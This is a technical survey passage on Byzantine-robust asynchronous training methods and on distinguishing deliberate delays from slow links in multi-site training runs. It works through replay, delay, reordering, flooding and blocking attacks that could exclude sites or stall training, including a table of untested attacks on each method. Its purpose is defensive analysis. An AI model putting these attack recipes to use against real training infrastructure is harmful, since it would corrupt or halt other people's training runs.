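Without dampening, training diverged. With e^(−0.5τ), an update of average staleness had a weight of only 0.0025, and training was slow. Training was fastest with e^(−0.2τ), which gives the same update about as much weight as 1/(1+τ) does. At higher staleness, 1/(1+τ) did better because the exponential weights became too small. Tests on handwritten characters gave similar results.

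In the milder of these two settings, the filters discarded 27.9% of gradients when Kardam used 1/(1+τ) and 19.6% when it used e^(−0.2τ). Both figures are below the 30% that Theorem 1 predicts when all ten workers are honest. The discarded gradients wasted computing power, but the researchers saw no loss of progress per model update.

In the only attack test, three of the ten workers multiplied their gradients by −10, and Kardam rejected all of these gradients. The paper doesn't report the final accuracy for this test or the share of honest gradients that Kardam also rejected. Damaskinos and colleagues describe their attack experiments as mostly illustrative, because nobody can test every possible attack, and rely on their proofs to show resilience.

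### Two possible versions of the test

Under these definitions, the server compares C with a quantile of the workers' K_p. In the noise-free example, both ratios measure curvature, but sampling error can make them very different.

Suppose sampling error accounts for most of the difference between any two gradients, so the two ratios have numerators of about the same size. The denominator of C is the length of one change to the model, and the denominator of K_p is the distance the model moved between the worker's two versions. If ten workers report in turn, those versions are ten changes apart. The distance between them is about ten times the length of one change if all the changes point the same way, or about three times if their directions are random. An honest gradient's C would then be three to ten times as large as a typical worker's K_p, and the server would reject most honest gradients.

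The proof of Theorem 1 assumes that the filter accepts the n − f workers with the smallest coefficients. This assumption would hold if the server tested each worker's own K_p against the threshold, and the 27.9% and 19.6% figures in the original experiments fit that version of the filter better. The two versions treat replay and delay quite differently.

| Gradient | If the server tests C | If the server tests K_p |
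|---|---|---|
| Honest, with large sampling error | Often rejected | Rejected about f/n of the time |
| Worker's own old gradient, sent again | Rejected if it is far from the last applied gradient | Always passes, because K_p is 0 |
| Copy of the last applied gradient | Always passes, because C is 0 | Usually passes |
| Honest but late | Usually rejected if the model has moved on | Usually passes, because time in transit doesn't change K_p |

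### Replayed gradients

A worker that sends the same gradient twice has a coefficient of zero, because the numerator of K_p is zero. This helps the worker pass the second version of the test, and it lowers the threshold for the other workers in both versions. If three of ten workers do this, the threshold falls to the fourth smallest of the seven honest coefficients. If the server tests K_p, it then rejects three of the seven honest workers, which is the worst case in Theorem 1. The attackers can do this without knowing the honest gradients.

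If the server tests C, the safest gradient for an attacker to copy is the one the server has just applied. Kardam's server sends each new model version to all workers, so a worker can recover that gradient by subtracting one version from the next and dividing by the learning rate and the weight.

Suppose three compromised workers do this in the one-parameter example when x = 1 and the last applied gradient is 2. Each sends 2, and each copy has a C of 0. The model moves from 1 to 0, then to −1 and −2. The frequency filter accepts the copies because they come from three different workers.

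The server then rejects the honest gradients that would correct the model. A fresh honest gradient at x = −2 is −2, but the last applied gradient was 2 and the last change had a length of 1, so C is 4 and the gradient fails the filter. The server would accept only gradients between 1 and 3, all of which push the model further from the best value. In real training, sampling error would let some honest gradients through and block others, so the model might recover. The example still shows that a few genuine gradients, sent at the wrong time, can make the filter reject honest ones.

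A compromised relay can use old messages to exclude an honest worker in another way. It waits until worker B is allowed to contribute again, then resends one of B's earlier updates before passing on the new one. If the old update passes the Lipschitz filter, the frequency filter counts it as B's turn and rejects B's new update. With f = 3, the old update is at least seven model changes old by then, so e^(−0.2τ) reduces its weight to 0.25 or less. A counter on each update would stop this attack, but Kardam doesn't include one.

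### Delayed and reordered gradients

Under the first version of the test, irregular delays matter more than long ones. Suppose the model moves the same distance in the same direction at every change, and the gradients have no sampling error. If the arriving gradient has staleness τ and the last applied one had staleness τ_last, then

C = h × |1 + τ_last − τ|,

where h is the curvature. Every worker's coefficient is also h, so the server accepts a gradient only if τ lies between τ_last and τ_last + 2. If ten workers report in turn, every gradient has a staleness of 9, and all of them pass. If an attacker holds one message until its staleness is 15, the server rejects it.

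Delaying a worker's messages can therefore exclude its data, even though the filter is meant to find dishonest workers. Damaskinos and colleagues acknowledge that the filter will reject slow workers still in a sharply curved region after the others have left. It can also reject fast workers that reach such a region first. They write on their conference poster that "Asynchrony can be viewed as Byzantine behavior".

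The order of arrival also affects which gradients pass, because the server compares each one with the last it applied. In the same example at x = 1, the last gradient was 2 and the last change had a length of 1. A relay holds two honest but noisy gradients, 2.8 and 3.5. If it releases 2.8 first, C is 0.8 and the server accepts it, moving the model by 1.4. The gradient of 3.5 then has a C of 0.5 and also passes. If the relay releases 3.5 first, C is 1.5 and the server rejects it, so reordering the two messages removes a valid gradient from training.

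The learning rate also affects this test, because calculating C involves dividing by the length of the last change. A smaller learning rate makes that change shorter and C larger. The workers' coefficients rise as well, but an honest gradient that differs slightly from the last one is less likely to pass when consecutive versions are almost identical.

### Stopping the run

The frequency filter needs 2f + 1 different workers for training to continue. An attacker who blocks n − 2f workers leaves only 2f, and training stops after at most 2f more model updates. With ten workers and f = 3, blocking four is enough. The attacker doesn't need any keys or have to alter any messages.

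Raising f protects against more dishonest workers but makes the run easier to stop.

| Setting for ten workers | Different workers needed | Workers an attacker must block |
|---|---|---|
| f = 1 | 3 | 8 |
| f = 2 | 5 | 6 |
| f = 3 | 7 | 4 |

Byzantine workers can slow the run by staying silent. If three of the ten do so, the seven honest workers must contribute in a fixed order, because the server can accept a gradient only from the one whose last contribution is the oldest. The run is then as slow as its slowest honest worker, and an outsider can stop it by blocking one honest worker's link to the server. The same happens if the Byzantine workers keep sending gradients that the Lipschitz filter rejects, because those gradients are never added to the list.

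The attacker can also slow the run without stopping it. Suppose each worker normally sends one gradient a second, and the attacker holds every message from four of the ten workers for an hour. The other six can supply at most six of every seven accepted gradients. The four delayed workers must supply the rest, but together they send only four an hour. The server can therefore accept at most 28 gradients an hour, instead of up to 36,000. It would accept fewer if the Lipschitz filter rejected any of the delayed gradients.

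In a run with four sites, Kardam could use f = 1 and would need gradients from three different sites, so blocking two would stop it. Nobody appears to have tested Kardam on DiLoCo's outer gradients. Each outer gradient sums up hundreds of local steps and depends on the inner learning rate, so the change from one to the next doesn't measure the loss's curvature as directly as the filter assumes.

### False version numbers

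Kardam's workers report which model version they used, so a Byzantine worker can avoid dampening by claiming that an old gradient is fresh. The Lipschitz filter doesn't detect the lie. If the server tests C, the false version number has no effect, because C doesn't depend on it. If the server tests K_p, the false number could even help the gradient pass, by making the worker's two model versions look further apart than they were.

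### The criticisms from Zeno++

Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) proposed *Zeno++*, which checks gradients against trusted data on the server. They had three main objections to Kardam's assumptions. First, Kardam must know which worker sent each gradient, but a Byzantine worker might use a false identity. Second, it assumes that at most a third of the workers are Byzantine. Third, it assumes that at least f + 1 of any 2f + 1 consecutive gradients come from honest workers, which they considered unrealistic when a Byzantine worker can send as many gradients as it likes.

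Signatures answer the first objection when a run has a fixed set of known sites, but not when a participant can register under many names. The one-third limit is real. Damaskinos and colleagues prove that the frequency filter enforces an honest majority among the gradients the server accepts, whatever arrives, so the last objection is wrong to treat that majority as an assumption. The filter's weakness is that the server may have to wait a long time for enough honest gradients.

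Xie and colleagues also tested Kardam with ten workers on CIFAR-10, using random delays. Without an attack, it converged more slowly than their own method, especially at longer delays. They then had four or eight of the workers multiply their gradients by −10. Kardam rejected all the malicious gradients but also nearly 99% of the honest ones. It did worse than training on the server's 2,500 validation images alone, and Xie and colleagues advised against using it.

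Both attacks exceed Kardam's limit of one third of the workers, and the frequency filter alone could explain the result. If the Lipschitz filter rejects everything from four of the ten workers, only six are left, but the frequency filter requires seven different workers when f = 3 and nine when f = 4. After a few changes to the model, the server would reject every gradient from the honest workers, and training would stop. With f = 8, the server would need 17 different workers, but the run has only ten. Xie and colleagues report using f = 2 in the test without an attack but don't give the value for the tests with one.

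### The criticisms from BASGD

*Buffered Asynchronous SGD for Byzantine Learning* (Yang and Li, 2023) reports a stronger test, comparing Kardam with BASGD, the paper's own method of combining gradients in groups. Yang and Li trained an image-recognition network on CIFAR-10 with 30 workers. Three workers, well within the number of attackers Kardam is meant to tolerate, multiplied their gradients by −10. Training with Kardam failed to converge at any value of f they tried. The table shows the share of gradients each filter rejected, out of 307,530 honest and 34,170 malicious ones.

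| Setting and sender | Frequency filter | Lipschitz filter | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 3, honest | 10.15% | 40.97% | 51.12% |
| f = 3, malicious | 10.77% | 40.31% | 51.08% |
| f = 8, honest | 28.28% | 28.26% | 56.53% |
| f = 8, malicious | 28.38% | 28.06% | 56.44% |
| f = 14, honest | 85.13% | 3.94% | 89.07% |
| f = 14, malicious | 84.83% | 4.26% | 89.08% |

Kardam rejected honest and malicious gradients at almost exactly the same rate, so about a tenth of the gradients it accepted were malicious. If the honest gradients were all roughly g and the malicious ones roughly −10g, the average accepted gradient would be 0.9g − 0.1 × 10g = −0.1g, which would push the model slightly in the wrong direction.

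The results for f = 3 also conflict with Theorem 1. With 30 workers, the Lipschitz filter should reject at most three of the 27 honest workers' updates, or 11%, but it rejected 41%. That would make sense if the program tested C and sampling error made C larger than the workers' own coefficients. At f = 14, the frequency filter was the main problem, because it required 29 different workers in a row and so left at most two of the 30 eligible at any time. An f of 14 also exceeds Kardam's limit of one third of the workers.

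The three papers report different results for how well Kardam detects this attack. Damaskinos et al. and Xie et al. found that it rejected every malicious gradient, but Yang and Li found that it rejected only about half at f = 3. The experiments used different numbers of workers, networks and learning rates. The learning rate was 0.0015 in the original tests and started at 0.1 in Yang and Li's. The implementations may also have tested different coefficients. None of the papers compares its code with another's, so why their results differ is unknown.

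Kardam did better in some of Yang and Li's other tests. Without an attack, it converged about as fast as ordinary asynchronous SGD, with slightly lower accuracy. When the malicious workers only added random noise, it still converged but lost significant accuracy. When three workers used "A Little is Enough", an attack that keeps false gradients close to the honest average, Kardam performed about as well as Yang and Li's own method. They attribute this to the attack being weak at that scale. Kardam took about 30% longer than ordinary asynchronous SGD for the same number of passes through the data. Damaskinos and colleagues had expected the extra computation to be negligible.

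Yang and Li came closest to testing false gradients combined with delay. Their test added three workers that were ten times slower than the rest, while three others sent false gradients based on what the honest workers had sent. BASGD with momentum outperformed Kardam over a wide range of settings. The slow workers were honest and equally slow throughout, so the test did not include an attacker who chose which messages to hold or when to release them.

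*Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) describes a related weakness of the Lipschitz filter. In its system, LiuBei, workers use a similar filter to check the models that servers send them. A dishonest server can pass this filter with a carefully chosen model that lies arbitrarily far from the correct ones, so LiuBei adds a second filter that limits how far the model may move between successive iterations. Such a limit could also stop a worker from accepting a very old model version in a replay attack.

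## What do later Byzantine-robust asynchronous methods add?

A synchronous server can limit the effect of a few false values by taking the median of all the workers' updates, but an asynchronous server has only the update that has just arrived. Kardam compares that update with earlier gradients. Later methods compare it with a gradient from trusted data, with other workers' recent updates or with estimates of what absent workers would have sent. Throttle, the newest, mainly limits each worker's weight.

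The published tests of these methods use false gradients, sometimes combined with random delays or flooding. No test has an attacker replay, hold back or reorder honest updates, so the claims below about those attacks are inferences from the algorithms.

### Checking against trusted data

In Zeno++, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2019, the server computes its own gradient v on a small set of trusted examples. When a worker's gradient arrives, the server rescales it to the length of v and accepts the result, g, if

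γ⟨v, g⟩ − ρ‖g‖² ≥ −γε.

Here γ is the learning rate, ⟨v, g⟩ is the inner product, and ρ and ε set how strict the test is. Because g and v have the same length, the rule is a limit on the angle θ between them:

cos θ ≥ ρ/γ − ε/‖v‖².

With the published settings, the right-hand side is 0.02 − 0.1/‖v‖². If v has length 1, the server accepts any gradient within about 95 degrees of it. If v is shorter than 0.31, the server accepts any gradient, even one pointing the opposite way, though the rescaling keeps that step short.

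Zeno++ needs no limit on the workers' delays or on how many workers are malicious, and the server doesn't have to know who sent a gradient, but it does need trusted data that resemble the training data. In the tests where Kardam rejected nearly all honest gradients, Zeno++ with four malicious workers out of ten learned only slightly more slowly than ordinary asynchronous SGD did without an attack. With eight, it learned more slowly still but continued to improve. It also rejected about half of the honest gradients.

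Rescaling helps against stale and replayed gradients. In the one-parameter example, a late gradient of 8 moved the model from 1 to −3. Zeno++ would rescale that gradient to 1, the length of a fresh gradient, and the model would move to 0.5. If the model were already past the best value, at −1, the old gradient would point the wrong way and fail the test.

A replayed gradient can do more harm when the model has many parameters. A gradient at 85 degrees to v passes Zeno++'s test, although it is almost perpendicular to v. The errors in fresh gradients partly cancel, but replayed copies add up in that perpendicular direction. In the experiments, the server recomputed v only every ten updates, so ten copies could pass before the comparison changed. Zeno++ has no counters to detect the copies.

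According to Gao and colleagues, AFLGuard, like Zeno++, checks updates against a reference from trusted data. They tested both methods with 100 trusted examples. Even without an attack, the error rate on pictures of clothing was 17% for Zeno++ and 22% for AFLGuard, compared with 12% for ordinary asynchronous SGD. Both methods became much more vulnerable to simple attacks when the workers' data differed strongly. A site with unusual data could therefore lose influence even if its updates aren't delayed, because its honest gradients may not match those from the server's trusted examples.

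### Collecting updates in buffers

BASGD, by Yang and Li, needs no trusted data. The server assigns each worker to one of B buffers, and each buffer stores the average of the gradients it receives. Once every buffer contains at least one gradient, the server combines the B averages with a robust rule such as the median, updates the model and empties the buffers. Workers never wait, because the server returns the latest model after every message.

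A median of B values tolerates (B − 1)/2 false ones, rounded down, so Yang and Li suggest 2r + 1 buffers if up to r workers may be malicious. In a variant called BASGDm, workers send a running average of their gradients, which reduces the influence of false updates. The convergence theorems show that almost any robust rule for synchronous training also works with buffers, although more training doesn't remove all of the error.

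Buffers are good at limiting the damage from a replay. If four of five buffers hold a fresh gradient of 1 and the fifth holds an old gradient of 8, the median is still 1. A worker that sends 1,000 copies fills only its own buffer, but the copies outweigh the updates from honest workers that share it. With 15 workers in five buffers, a relay that resent one worker's update 97 times would give that worker 98% of the weight in its buffer's average and leave the other two with 1% each.

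Delay is a bigger problem because the theorems require the total number of malicious and heavily delayed workers to be at most r. If r workers are already malicious, the guarantee no longer applies once an outsider heavily delays a single honest worker.

An attacker can also keep a buffer empty by blocking every worker assigned to it. If the model hasn't changed for a set time, the server discards the stored gradients and reassigns the workers that are still responding across all the buffers. This restarts training after an ordinary failure, but an attacker could avoid triggering the reassignment by releasing each held message just before the time runs out, making every step take almost the full interval. The interval was one second in Yang and Li's image test and five seconds in their language test, but a run with 45-minute exchanges would need a much longer one.

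### Weighting workers by their number of updates

In *Weight for Robustness* (Dahan and Levy, 2025), the server keeps the latest update from every worker. When a new update arrives, the server replaces that worker's old one and combines all the stored updates with a weighted median or a similar rule. Each worker's weight is the number of updates it has sent so far.

A worker that receives a new model draws a fresh example and computes the gradient on it for both the new model and the one it used before. It uses the difference between the two gradients to bring its running average up to date. The variance of an honest worker's average then shrinks in proportion to 1/s after s updates, so a worker with 100 updates deserves more weight than one with ten.

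Their theorem assumes that malicious workers send less than half of all updates at every point in the run. It also requires a convex loss, limits on how much each worker's delay varies, and delays that don't depend on the data. Under these conditions, the error falls towards zero as training continues. No earlier asynchronous method had guaranteed this with malicious workers present. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 17 workers, eight of them malicious and sending 30% or 40% of the updates, the weighted rules were more accurate than unweighted ones.

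Weighting sites by their update counts lets an attacker increase a site's influence by replaying its messages. For example, if four sites have each sent 100 updates and a compromised relay resends one site's latest message 201 times, a server that doesn't check for copies raises that site's count to 301 out of 601. The site then has more than half of the total weight, so the weighted median equals its update in every coordinate. The other three sites no longer affect the model, even though every message came from an honest worker. A server that issued a counter with each task would reject all 201 copies.

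A blocked site keeps its last update and its weight, so its influence falls gradually as other sites continue to send updates and its share of the total weight shrinks. Meanwhile, its old update can move the model in a direction that no longer helps.

### Estimating the missing updates

SecureAFL, published by Gao and colleagues in 2026, is the newest of these defences designed for federated learning. The server first calculates a coefficient from the worker's two latest updates, much as Kardam does, and accepts the new one if its coefficient is no higher than the 80th percentile of those recorded so far, so roughly the lowest 80% pass. It then estimates what every other worker would send for the current model:

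estimated update = last update + H × (current model − model used for the last update).

H approximates how that worker's gradient changes as the parameters move, based on the last three recorded changes. Finally, the server takes the coordinate-wise median of the new update and all the estimates. If the new update fails the first test, the server uses only the estimates.

The guarantee assumes that fewer than half of the workers are malicious, delays are limited and the estimates are reasonably accurate. In a test on pictures of clothing, the estimates' average error was 81% of the true update's length early in training and 59% near the end. These errors are large, but the complete method still performed well. The table shows error rates on CIFAR-10 with 50 workers, ten of them malicious. The adaptive attack adjusts its false updates to the defence.

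| Method | No attack | Random noise | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asynchronous SGD | 22% | 80% | 86% |
| Kardam | 25% | 45% | 87% |
| BASGD | 29% | 81% | 89% |
| Zeno++ | 23% | 33% | 32% |
| AFLGuard | 25% | 37% | 37% |
| SecureAFL | 23% | 30% | 35% |

Zeno++ did slightly better than SecureAFL against the adaptive attack, but Zeno++ had trusted data. In a separate test on the clothing pictures, SecureAFL's error stayed low as the maximum delay rose from 5 to 50 changes, while Kardam and BASGD became unstable. The delays were random, so the test doesn't show what happens when an attacker chooses them.

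In SecureAFL, a blocked site still counts in the median because the server keeps estimating its updates, though the estimates will probably get worse the longer the site is silent. A replayed update counts only once in the median. But each message makes the server take another step, so flooding it with messages forces it to take many steps based mostly on estimates.

Copies can also weaken the first test. As with Kardam, a compromised worker that repeats its gradient gets a coefficient of 0, so the gradient passes and the server adds the 0 to its list. Once more than 80% of the list is zeros, the threshold is 0 and almost every honest update fails. The server would then rely on estimates and the attacker's copies. Gao and colleagues tested a version that used only estimates. Without an attack, its error on the clothing pictures was 41%, compared with 12% for the full method.

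### How Throttle limits fast workers

Otsuka and colleagues designed Throttle, published in September 2026, specifically to withstand flooding. It divides training into rounds, and a round ends only when every one of the n workers has sent at least one update. The server applies each update on arrival, but multiplies the learning rate by a weight:

- **First update from a worker in the round:** 1/n
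- **Second:** 1/q
- **Third:** 1/q²
- **Fourth:** 1/q³, and so on

Here q is a number above 1 that the operators choose. However many updates a worker sends, its total weight in a round stays below

1/n + 1/q + 1/q² + … = 1/n + 1/(q − 1).

A very large q gives the repeats almost no weight, so Throttle behaves like synchronous training. It resembles ordinary asynchronous SGD when q is close to 1.

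When a round ends, the server sends the current model to all workers and discards any computation still in progress. All workers' first updates in the next round therefore start from the same model version, which lets the server apply a robust rule to them. In the experiments, the server compared each first update with the average from the previous round and limited how far the two could differ. It also clipped repeated updates to a maximum length.

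The limit on a worker's weight is loose at the values of q that Otsuka and colleagues tested. All the first updates in a round have a combined weight of 1, but one flooding worker can reach a total weight of about 2 with q = 1.5 and about 10 with q = 1.1. With 20 workers and q = 1.5, a worker's first four updates have weights of 0.05, 0.67, 0.44 and 0.30, so its second update counts about 13 times as much as its first.

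The convergence theorem holds however large a share of the updates malicious workers send, but it leaves an error that more training doesn't remove. With b malicious workers and no honest gradient longer than G, one part of that error is of order

θG²b²/(q − 1)²,

where θ is the number of rounds divided by the total weight of the steps. The weight limit implies that θ is at least (q − 1)/(q − 1 + n). With 20 workers, five of them malicious, this part of the bound is therefore at least 2.4G² for q = 1.5 and 12G² for q = 1.1, leaving out constant factors. The squared gradient can never exceed G² anyway, so at these settings the theorem guarantees nothing useful and the case for Throttle rests on the experiments.

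### The flooding tests

Otsuka and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. They used 25 workers according to the main text, or 20 according to the appendix, and both say that five were malicious. Each run lasted 16,000 honest updates, and the malicious workers sent 33%, 60%, 83% or 94% of all updates. Every malicious message contained the same random vector of length 10 in one version of the attack, and a new random vector in the other.

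Throttle kept its accuracy high in all these tests. With the fixed vector, it did better than BASGDm even at the highest rates. Under flooding, it also beat the weighted-geometric-median version of Dahan and Levy's method. That method assumes that malicious workers send less than half of the updates, and three of the four rates broke that assumption. BASGDm used 11 buffers. Five flooding workers can take over five of them, the most that a median of 11 values can tolerate, and outweigh any honest workers that share those buffers.

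The weights explain much of Throttle's advantage. With the appendix's 20 workers, the slowest honest worker sends about one in every 120 honest updates. In a round with 120 honest updates, the malicious workers send about 1,800 messages at the highest rate. If every worker sends its expected number, the attackers have 94% of the messages but 29% of the total weight with q = 1.5, or 43% with q = 1.1. Clipping weakens them further by cutting their repeated vectors from a length of 10 to 1.

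Flooding with one fixed vector is the closest of these tests to replay, because the server receives the same content thousands of times. But the vector was random and never a valid gradient. A real old gradient would often still reduce the loss at first and do harm only after the model had trained further. The malicious workers also sent the copies under their own names, whereas a relay would resend them under an honest worker's name.

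Throttle did badly against the Empire attack, which doesn't depend on flooding. Every third update came from a malicious worker and contained −6 times the average of the honest workers' latest gradients. Throttle reached 59.6% and 61.5% accuracy, compared with 96.0% for BASGDm and 94.0% for Dahan and Levy's method. Otsuka and colleagues expect that tuning the clipping and adding momentum, which both other methods used, would narrow the gap.

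Clipping may be part of the reason. Suppose the true gradient has a length of 0.2 and sampling error adds about 1 to each worker's estimate. After clipping to length 1, an honest gradient moves the model only about 0.2 in the right direction, because most of its length is error. An attacker who averages 15 honest gradients removes much of that error, so the reversed average, also clipped to length 1, moves the model about 0.6 in the wrong direction. If attackers have a third of the weight, they push the model back by about 0.2, while the honest workers move it forward by only about 0.13. An attacker who reverses a single noisy gradient gains much less, and Throttle withstood that attack.

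### What one silent worker does to Throttle

Throttle's rounds can't end while a worker is missing, and the published algorithm sets no time limit on them. An attacker who permanently blocks one worker therefore keeps the round open, and every update from the others counts for less than the one before. The calculation below follows from the published weights, but Otsuka and colleagues didn't test this case.

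| Repeated updates already sent by each remaining worker | Weight of the latest with q = 1.1 | Weight of the latest with q = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.39 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0.0003 |
| 100 | 0.00007 | Practically 0 |

With q = 1.5, everything a worker sends after its twentieth repeat adds up to less than a thousandth of one full step, however long it continues. The machines keep running and the server keeps accepting updates, but the model practically stops changing. An on-path attacker needs to block only one worker to cause this, whereas stopping Kardam with ten workers and f = 3 requires blocking four. A malicious worker can cause the same stall by sending nothing.

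Otsuka and colleagues tested a slow worker, using 40 workers on a simple regression problem with no attacker. After computing each gradient, one worker slept for 100 times as long as the computation had taken. This had little effect on progress per computed gradient. But the slow worker still supplied 1.7% of the updates, where an equal share would have been 2.5%, so rounds continued to end regularly.

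An attacker who only delays the missing worker's message decides when each round ends. When the attacker releases that message, the server also discards whatever the other workers are computing. If four sites computed for 45 minutes between exchanges, each release could waste up to 45 minutes of work at each of the other three. A time limit would keep training moving, but it would let an attacker exclude a site by delaying its messages.

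When an attacker replays an old update, the first copy counts as the worker's report for the round, so the server may end the round without anything new from that worker. Further copies reduce the weight of the worker's later updates. If a relay sends ten copies in an honest worker's name before passing on the real update, that update gets a weight of only 0.017 with q = 1.5. Rejecting duplicates before they reach Throttle would prevent this.

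### Use with DiLoCo

None of these papers tests its method on DiLoCo-style training of a language model. Yang and Li included a language task, but their workers sent a gradient or its running average after each computation, not an outer gradient after hundreds of local steps.

Adapting the methods would be difficult. Zeno++ would need a trusted outer gradient for comparison, and computing one could take the server as many steps as a worker's whole round. SecureAFL would have to store three past changes in each site's updates and three in the model. For four sites and a 12-billion-parameter model, that is about 180 billion numbers, or 720 gigabytes at four bytes each. SecureAFL's estimates, like Kardam's filter, rely on updates changing smoothly with the model, which is less certain for outer gradients.

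The last column of the table gives an untested attack that could exploit each method's rule.

| Method | Main assumptions | Delays in the tests | Untested attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeno++ | Trusted data resemble the training data | Random, up to 15 changes | Send copies of an old gradient before the server updates its own |
| AFLGuard | Trusted data resemble the workers' data | Random, up to 50 changes | Replay old updates or delay a chosen worker |
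| BASGD | Malicious and heavily delayed workers together number at most r | Set separately for each worker | Hold one buffer's messages until just before the time limit |
| Dahan and Levy | Less than half of updates are malicious, and the loss is convex | Random, with some workers faster than others | Replay one worker's update until it has more than half the weight |
| SecureAFL | Fewer than half of workers are malicious, and delays have a limit | Random, up to 50 changes | Send identical gradients to lower the threshold |
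| Throttle | Workers share one data distribution, gradients have a limit, and every worker keeps reporting | Random, with some workers much faster than others | Block one worker permanently |

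## How can an attack be told from a slow link?

An operator can't tell from a single late message whether an attacker delayed it. The server receives no update by the expected time whether a site's chips have failed, a worker is still computing, a router is congested or someone is blocking the link. To distinguish these causes, operators need records from several places and many rounds.

### Silent and slow machines

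*Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (Fischer, Lynch and Paterson, 1985) studies computers that must agree on a yes-or-no value. Its model sets no limit on how long a message may take or how slowly a computer may run. The computers have no synchronised clocks, so they can't use time-outs, and none can tell whether another has stopped or is just very slow. In this model, no method of reaching agreement is certain to finish if even one computer may stop without warning. This is true even though the network in the proof eventually delivers every message, unaltered and exactly once.

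The theorem concerns agreement between computers. A single training server has a clock and can combine updates without other computers' agreement, so the theorem doesn't rule out asynchronous training. But if the server knows only that a site has sent nothing, it faces the same uncertainty.

Real networks usually deliver messages within some time limit. In *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony* (1988), Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer modelled this in two ways: either the limit always holds but is unknown, or it is known but holds only from some unknown moment onwards. They warn against choosing a limit and treating every late computer as faulty, because a limit set too low could soon make all the computers count as faulty. Their methods never produce conflicting decisions, however late the messages are, and they reach a decision once delays stay within the limit for long enough. Four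 sites could use such a method to vote on excluding one of them, even if one site was dishonest. Signing messages wouldn't let them tolerate a second dishonest site unless the delay limit was known and always held.

A failure detector is a program that lists the computers it suspects of having crashed. *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems* (Chandra and Toueg, 1996) classifies detectors by completeness, which means eventually suspecting every crashed computer, and accuracy, which limits false suspicions. In the paper's example, each computer regularly sends a message to show that it is running. If a message doesn't arrive in time, the detector suspects the sender. If the message arrives later, the detector withdraws the suspicion and allows that sender more time in future. In many practical systems, the allowed time eventually becomes long enough for false suspicions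 to stop.

An attacker could exploit this rule to lengthen the time-out. If the time-out starts at one minute and doubles after each mistake, the attacker can raise it to 64 minutes by holding six messages in turn, each for slightly longer than the current time-out. The time-out therefore needs an upper limit.

False suspicions also do more harm in training than in the agreement methods of Chandra and Toueg, where they can prevent a decision but can't cause a wrong one. If a training server continues without a site it wrongly suspects, it produces a different model.

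### How late honest machines are

Hardware fails often enough to explain many of the times a site goes silent. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025) cites Meta's figure of one failure about every 2.78 hours on 16,000 chips. At that rate, a site with 4,000 chips would have one about every 11 hours.

Congestion can also last for hours. In *GREYHOUND*, Wu, Wang and colleagues ran test jobs on a shared cluster of more than 10,000 chips. Of 107 jobs that each used four machines, 42 slowed down because of network congestion, for 24 minutes on average. Of 27 large jobs, 16 slowed down, for 72 minutes on average. The longest slowdown lasted nearly ten hours. In one large job, congestion and an overheating chip together cut training to a tenth of its normal speed.

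Computation caused most delays on a dedicated cluster with ample bandwidth. In *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis*, Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) examined 3,079 jobs at ByteDance. They estimated that 42.5% of the jobs ran at least 10% slower than they would have if all the machines had kept pace.

Very short delays matter when machines synchronise at every step. In *Attack of the Bubbles* (2026), Wu, Cao and colleagues added 30 milliseconds to the delay on one link, and a training step took up to eight times as long. *Mycroft* (2025) points out that symptoms such as time-outs tend to appear on all machines, which hides their source. A server that receives a separate update from each site every ten minutes can at least identify which site's update is late.

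### What the records can show

Signed times show where a delay arose. The worker signs the time it sent the update, and the server signs the time the update arrived. If the worker sent the update on time and it arrived late, the delay arose on the way. If the signed sending time is late, either the site was slow or a compromised worker gave a false time. The records don't show what caused a delay on the way, because a congested router and a malicious one would produce the same times.

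An attacker might try to disguise a delay by shifting the site's clock. Common clock protocols assume that messages take equally long in both directions, so holding messages in one direction for a time d shifts the clock by d/2. To make a 30-second hold look like slow computation, the attacker would have to hold the site's clock requests for a minute, and the unusually long round trip would reveal this.

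The site can send a hash of each update over a second route, such as a satellite connection. If the hash arrives on time but the update doesn't, the site has finished its work and the problem lies on the main route. The site can also send decoys, which are encrypted messages the same size as an update, over the main route at random times. If decoys repeatedly arrive on time and real updates don't, a general lack of capacity is unlikely to be the cause. Short test messages are less useful because congestion may delay a large transfer but hardly affect a small one.

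Comparing the sites' staleness histories shows whether delays are concentrated on one site. If every late update were equally likely to come from any of four sites, the chance of ten in a row coming from the same site would be 4 × (1/4)¹⁰, or about 1 in 260,000. Such a run gives operators a reason to inspect that site's link, but it doesn't show that anyone is attacking it, because honest machines also differ in reliability. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a cluster of 63 machines in which three accounted for more than half of all the times operators left a machine out of a job.

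In a run across several sites, different organisations may hold the records. In Lablup's study, five organisations shared their monitoring data and together traced a storage bottleneck that appeared with 60 machines but not in tests with two to four.

The server needs the worker's log to work out why it received a duplicate update. If the worker resent the update because an acknowledgement was lost, its log contains two sends. If the log contains only one, the second copy was made somewhere between the worker and the server. The cause could be an attacker, or a storage system that sometimes delivers a message twice. A delay attack creates no duplicates, so their absence doesn't rule one out.

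Delays may also depend on the training data or the phase of training, sometimes for innocent reasons. Lin, Jiang and colleagues found that the computing time for a batch rose with the sum of the squared lengths of its texts. By that measure, one text of 32,000 tokens takes 32 times as long as 32 texts of 1,000 tokens each, so a site with long documents could always be late. They also found that Python's pauses to clear unused memory grew longer as a job went on, so delays can increase towards the end of training without an attack.

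Both effects make a worker send its update later, but they don't slow the update's trip to the server. A router can't sort encrypted updates by content if they are all the same size. If travel times still depend on content, that suggests interference by a host or relay that can read the updates.

An attacker without keys can still target a phase of training. Shuvo and colleagues explain that radio scheduling signals contain a repeating pattern of download, silence and upload. An outsider can count these cycles to estimate how far training has progressed.

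Operators can also measure the damage afterwards. The system in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* logs the order of events so that engineers can repeat a run exactly. They could then repeat it without the delays and compare the two models, although this would not show who or what caused the delays.

### A run with four sites

Suppose sites A, B, C and D each compute for ten minutes per round, and their updates normally reach the server 20 seconds later. The server waits up to 60 seconds for all four updates, then goes ahead if it has at least three, its quorum. If we ignore the time needed to send back the new model, a normal round lasts 620 seconds, and 1,000 rounds take just over seven days.

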